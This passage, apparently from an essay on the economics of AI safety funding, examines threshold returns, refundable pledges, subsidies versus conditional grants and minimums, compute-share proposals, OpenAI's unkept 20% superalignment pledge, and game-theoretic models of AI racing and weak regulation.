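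If the curve were a step at 10% of GDP, joint spending would be stable with any number of countries, because the programme would fail if any one of them withdrew. A sharp threshold therefore makes a joint programme harder to start but easier to maintain.

### Refundable pledges

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied a simple remedy in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). Each funder makes a pledge, and the organiser carries out the project if the pledges cover its cost and refunds everyone if they don't. In the example, a funder who pledges $2 billion either loses nothing or gains $4 billion in return, so it can pledge without believing that the others will probably pay.

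Even with refunds, the programme can go unfunded. If nobody else pledges, a single pledge can't complete it, so a funder loses nothing by withholding its pledge. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude such outcomes by assuming that funders avoid pointless strategies and allow for a small chance that others will act unexpectedly. In the outcomes that remain, pledges add up to exactly the cost. A funder may still hold back in the hope that others will cover its share. The result also assumes that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else.

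A refund rule can create a threshold on a smooth curve that has none. Suppose 20 countries each pledge 15.3% of GDP on condition that all the others do too. Each country then chooses between a net gain of 0.405 and no gain, so pledging is worthwhile.

However, the countries may not want to enforce the rule. If one country refuses to pay, the other 19 can still spend 14.5% of world GDP, which would remove 94% of the removable risk. They would be better off going ahead than taking their money back, and the country that refused may expect them to do so. The rule therefore needs an independent trustee who has no power to waive it. Refunds also protect funders only until the money is spent. If the organiser underestimates the threshold, the pledges reach their target, but the programme fails and nobody gets a refund.

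### Subsidies set at the margin

When a company's decisions affect other people, economists usually recommend a tax equal to the marginal harm or a subsidy equal to the marginal benefit, but this can fail. In *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (1972), William Baumol and David Bradford proved that a strong enough harmful side effect makes the economy's set of production possibilities non-convex. There may then be several local optima, and prices or taxes that reflect marginal harm can keep the economy at one that isn't the best overall.

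David Starrett's *Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities* traces the problem to the victim's ability to shut down. Once smoke has driven a laundry out of business, more smoke does it no further harm, so a tax equal to the marginal harm would be zero, even if a large cut in smoke would let the laundry reopen at a profit. The first small cut in smoke achieves nothing, like safety spending below a threshold.

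In the logistic example from information security, the expected loss from a breach is $200,000, and the best investment for society is $74,900. If the firm bears only 30% of the loss, its own expected loss is $60,000. Its best investment is zero until that figure reaches $74,600, so it spends nothing.

The first dollar of security spending would save other people 14 cents, but if the government sets a subsidy at that rate, the firm still spends nothing. The firm's best budget jumps from zero to about $62,700 only when the subsidy approaches 20 cents per dollar. At the best budget for society, $74,900, the last dollar saves other people 70 cents, and a subsidy at that rate leads the firm to spend the full amount.

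The 14-cent subsidy fails because the government measured the benefit at zero spending, the same mistake as in the marginal test. A firm that adjusts its budget in small steps would stay at zero even with the 70-cent subsidy, because its first dollar of safety spending would cost it 30 cents and save it only 6.

A tax can also work if it charges the firm for all the remaining expected harm, not just for a small change in it. The firm then faces the full $200,000 and, if it compares complete budgets, spends $74,900. For AI catastrophe, however, the government would have to measure each company's hazard, and the tax could be more than the company can pay.

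### Comparing a subsidy, a grant and a required minimum

The next table compares policies for this firm, assuming it considers complete budgets. Society's net gain is the total reduction in expected loss minus security spending, ignoring any cost of raising taxes.

| Policy | Firm spends | Government pays | Firm's own gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 14% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
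| Subsidy of 20% | $62,800 | $12,600 | $300 | $105,600 |
| Subsidy of 70% | $74,900 | $52,400 | $34,400 | $114,500 |
| Grant of $18,100 for spending at least $74,900 | $74,900 | $18,100 | about $0 | $114,500 |
| Required minimum of $74,900 | $74,900 | $0 | −$18,100 | $114,500 |

The conditional grant achieves as much as the 70% subsidy for about a third of the public cost, because the government pays only what the firm needs to break even. The grant has to be conditional because if the firm could keep the $18,100 whatever it did, it would still spend nothing on security. A required minimum costs the government nothing, but the firm bears the loss and may prefer to leave the market.

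The grant and the minimum both require the government to know roughly where the threshold is. For the 70% subsidy, it needs to know only how much of the loss falls on other people, and the firm works out the budget. A government that knows less about security than the firm does may reasonably accept the subsidy's higher cost.

### Minimums below the threshold

A required minimum of $10,000 would reduce the expected loss by 1.7%, or about $3,400, so it would cost about three times as much as it saved. Raising the minimum can affect two firms very differently if they bear different shares of the loss.

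| Required minimum | Spending if the firm bears 10% of the loss | Society's net gain | Spending if the firm bears 30% | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | −$6,600 | $10,000 | −$6,600 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 | $59,300 | $98,600 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $2,100 | $59,300 | $98,600 |
| $74,900 | $74,900 | $114,500 | $74,900 | $114,500 |

The firm that bears 10% of the loss never spends more than the minimum. For this firm, any minimum below about $28,800 is worse for society than no minimum. The firm that bears 30% spends more than the minimum once the minimum passes about $13,600. It can no longer avoid the unproductive early spending, so the remaining $39,300 needed to reach the steep part of the curve becomes worthwhile.

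A low minimum can therefore work by accident, but only if the firm has a large stake in the outcome and compares complete budgets. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company responsible, so the first firm is the more realistic example.

### The percentages proposed for AI

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that each frontier AI company use a minimum share of its computing power to serve outside customers and another for published safety research. In its example, these minimums are 70% and 25%, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The minimums would slow AI progress as well as fund safety, so they could reduce risk even if the safety research fell short of a threshold. They would also be a drastic change, since according to Gan, one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going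 to uses other than serving paying customers.

Publication discourages companies from disguising capability research as safety research, because a company that did so would bear the full cost but share the results with competitors. It also lets every company's research count towards a shared threshold. A legal minimum obliges all the companies to contribute at once, which removes the outcome in which nobody pays, though they may duplicate one another's work.

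The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. The government would raise it, for example to 25%, once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. If returns are S-shaped, 5% may produce little visible safety progress, and the government might never raise the minimum. If, as Gan assumes, a lab at full speed already gives safety 5% of its computing power, the minimum may not increase spending either. A small pilot could still show whether auditors can enforce the rules.

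In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share covers only research budgets, so it isn't directly comparable with 25% of all computing power. In Gan's scenario, research of both kinds takes 55% of computing power, and a third of that is about 18% of the total.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests incentives that apply only when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. These would give companies reasons to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. If returns to safety spending are S-shaped, a weak incentive might not make a large safety programme worthwhile, and companies could respond only by spreading existing AI.

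### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 1.25% of the total four years later.

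Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. About six anonymous sources said that the team received nothing close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

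One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The difference matters if a research project needs a minimum amount of computing power at one time. A legal minimum would have to specify what total the percentage applies to, what period it covers and who checks it.

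The same source said that the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team still published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. This is consistent with a threshold, but a shortage would also block projects if returns diminished from the start.

OpenAI gave no derivation for its 20%, and the AI Futures Project offers its 25% only as an example. Neither figure comes from an estimate of how much safety work would be enough. Bengio and co-authors propose one third, which can't be based on a measured threshold either, since nobody has measured one. Any of these shares could be far above or below a threshold.

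### Rivals facing a threshold they cannot buy

Companies can also reduce risk by slowing down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. If the more advanced firm's AI exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk, per unit of time, of a disaster that would end their profits.

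If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with the safety threshold is stable and racing is not. In between, both outcomes are stable. In one of the paper's examples, two equally advanced firms that start at the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both keep pace with it, and about 0.345 if both race. Racing is still stable, because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses profits and gains only temporary safety.

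Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever AI is above the threshold, and the profit assumptions are the same. By the paper's formulas, of the two outcomes, only racing is stable if the threshold rises at less than 10% of full development speed. Both are stable between 10% and 55%, and racing is no longer stable above 55%. A government that sped up safety progress from 54% to 56% could therefore change how the firms behave, even if its spending had ordinary diminishing returns. But if the hazard instead grows gradually as AI moves further above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety progress is almost as fast as AI development.

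Restraint in this model can be conditional, like a refundable pledge, with each firm slowing down only while the other does. But a firm can't recover the time it lost before discovering its rival was racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of hazards, restraint breaks down if detection takes longer than a certain time. Outside evaluators who can see a company's unreleased models would speed up detection.

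### When a weak safety rule backfires

A weak minimum can reduce safety as well as waste money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. If a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the specialist only, the developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference.

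In their worked example, revenue is split equally. Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25, giving the final product a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires 0.49, the developer contributes nothing and the specialist contributes the full 0.49. Safety falls slightly, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

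Revenue rises in a straight line with safety, and each firm's costs rise more and more steeply, so each firm's profit from its own safety work has a single peak. The rule backfires because the developer changes its behaviour, not because of an S-shaped curve. Below the threshold in an S-shaped curve, a weak minimum makes the product slightly safer but costs more than the improvement is worth.

The remedies differ too. A government facing an S-shaped curve has to set the minimum high enough to reach the productive range. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a minimum for the specialist can't backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level the firms would reach without regulation. The regulator can also set minimums for both firms. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the final product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.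 Without the rule, each firm would profit from the other's extra effort but would have no reason to make its own.
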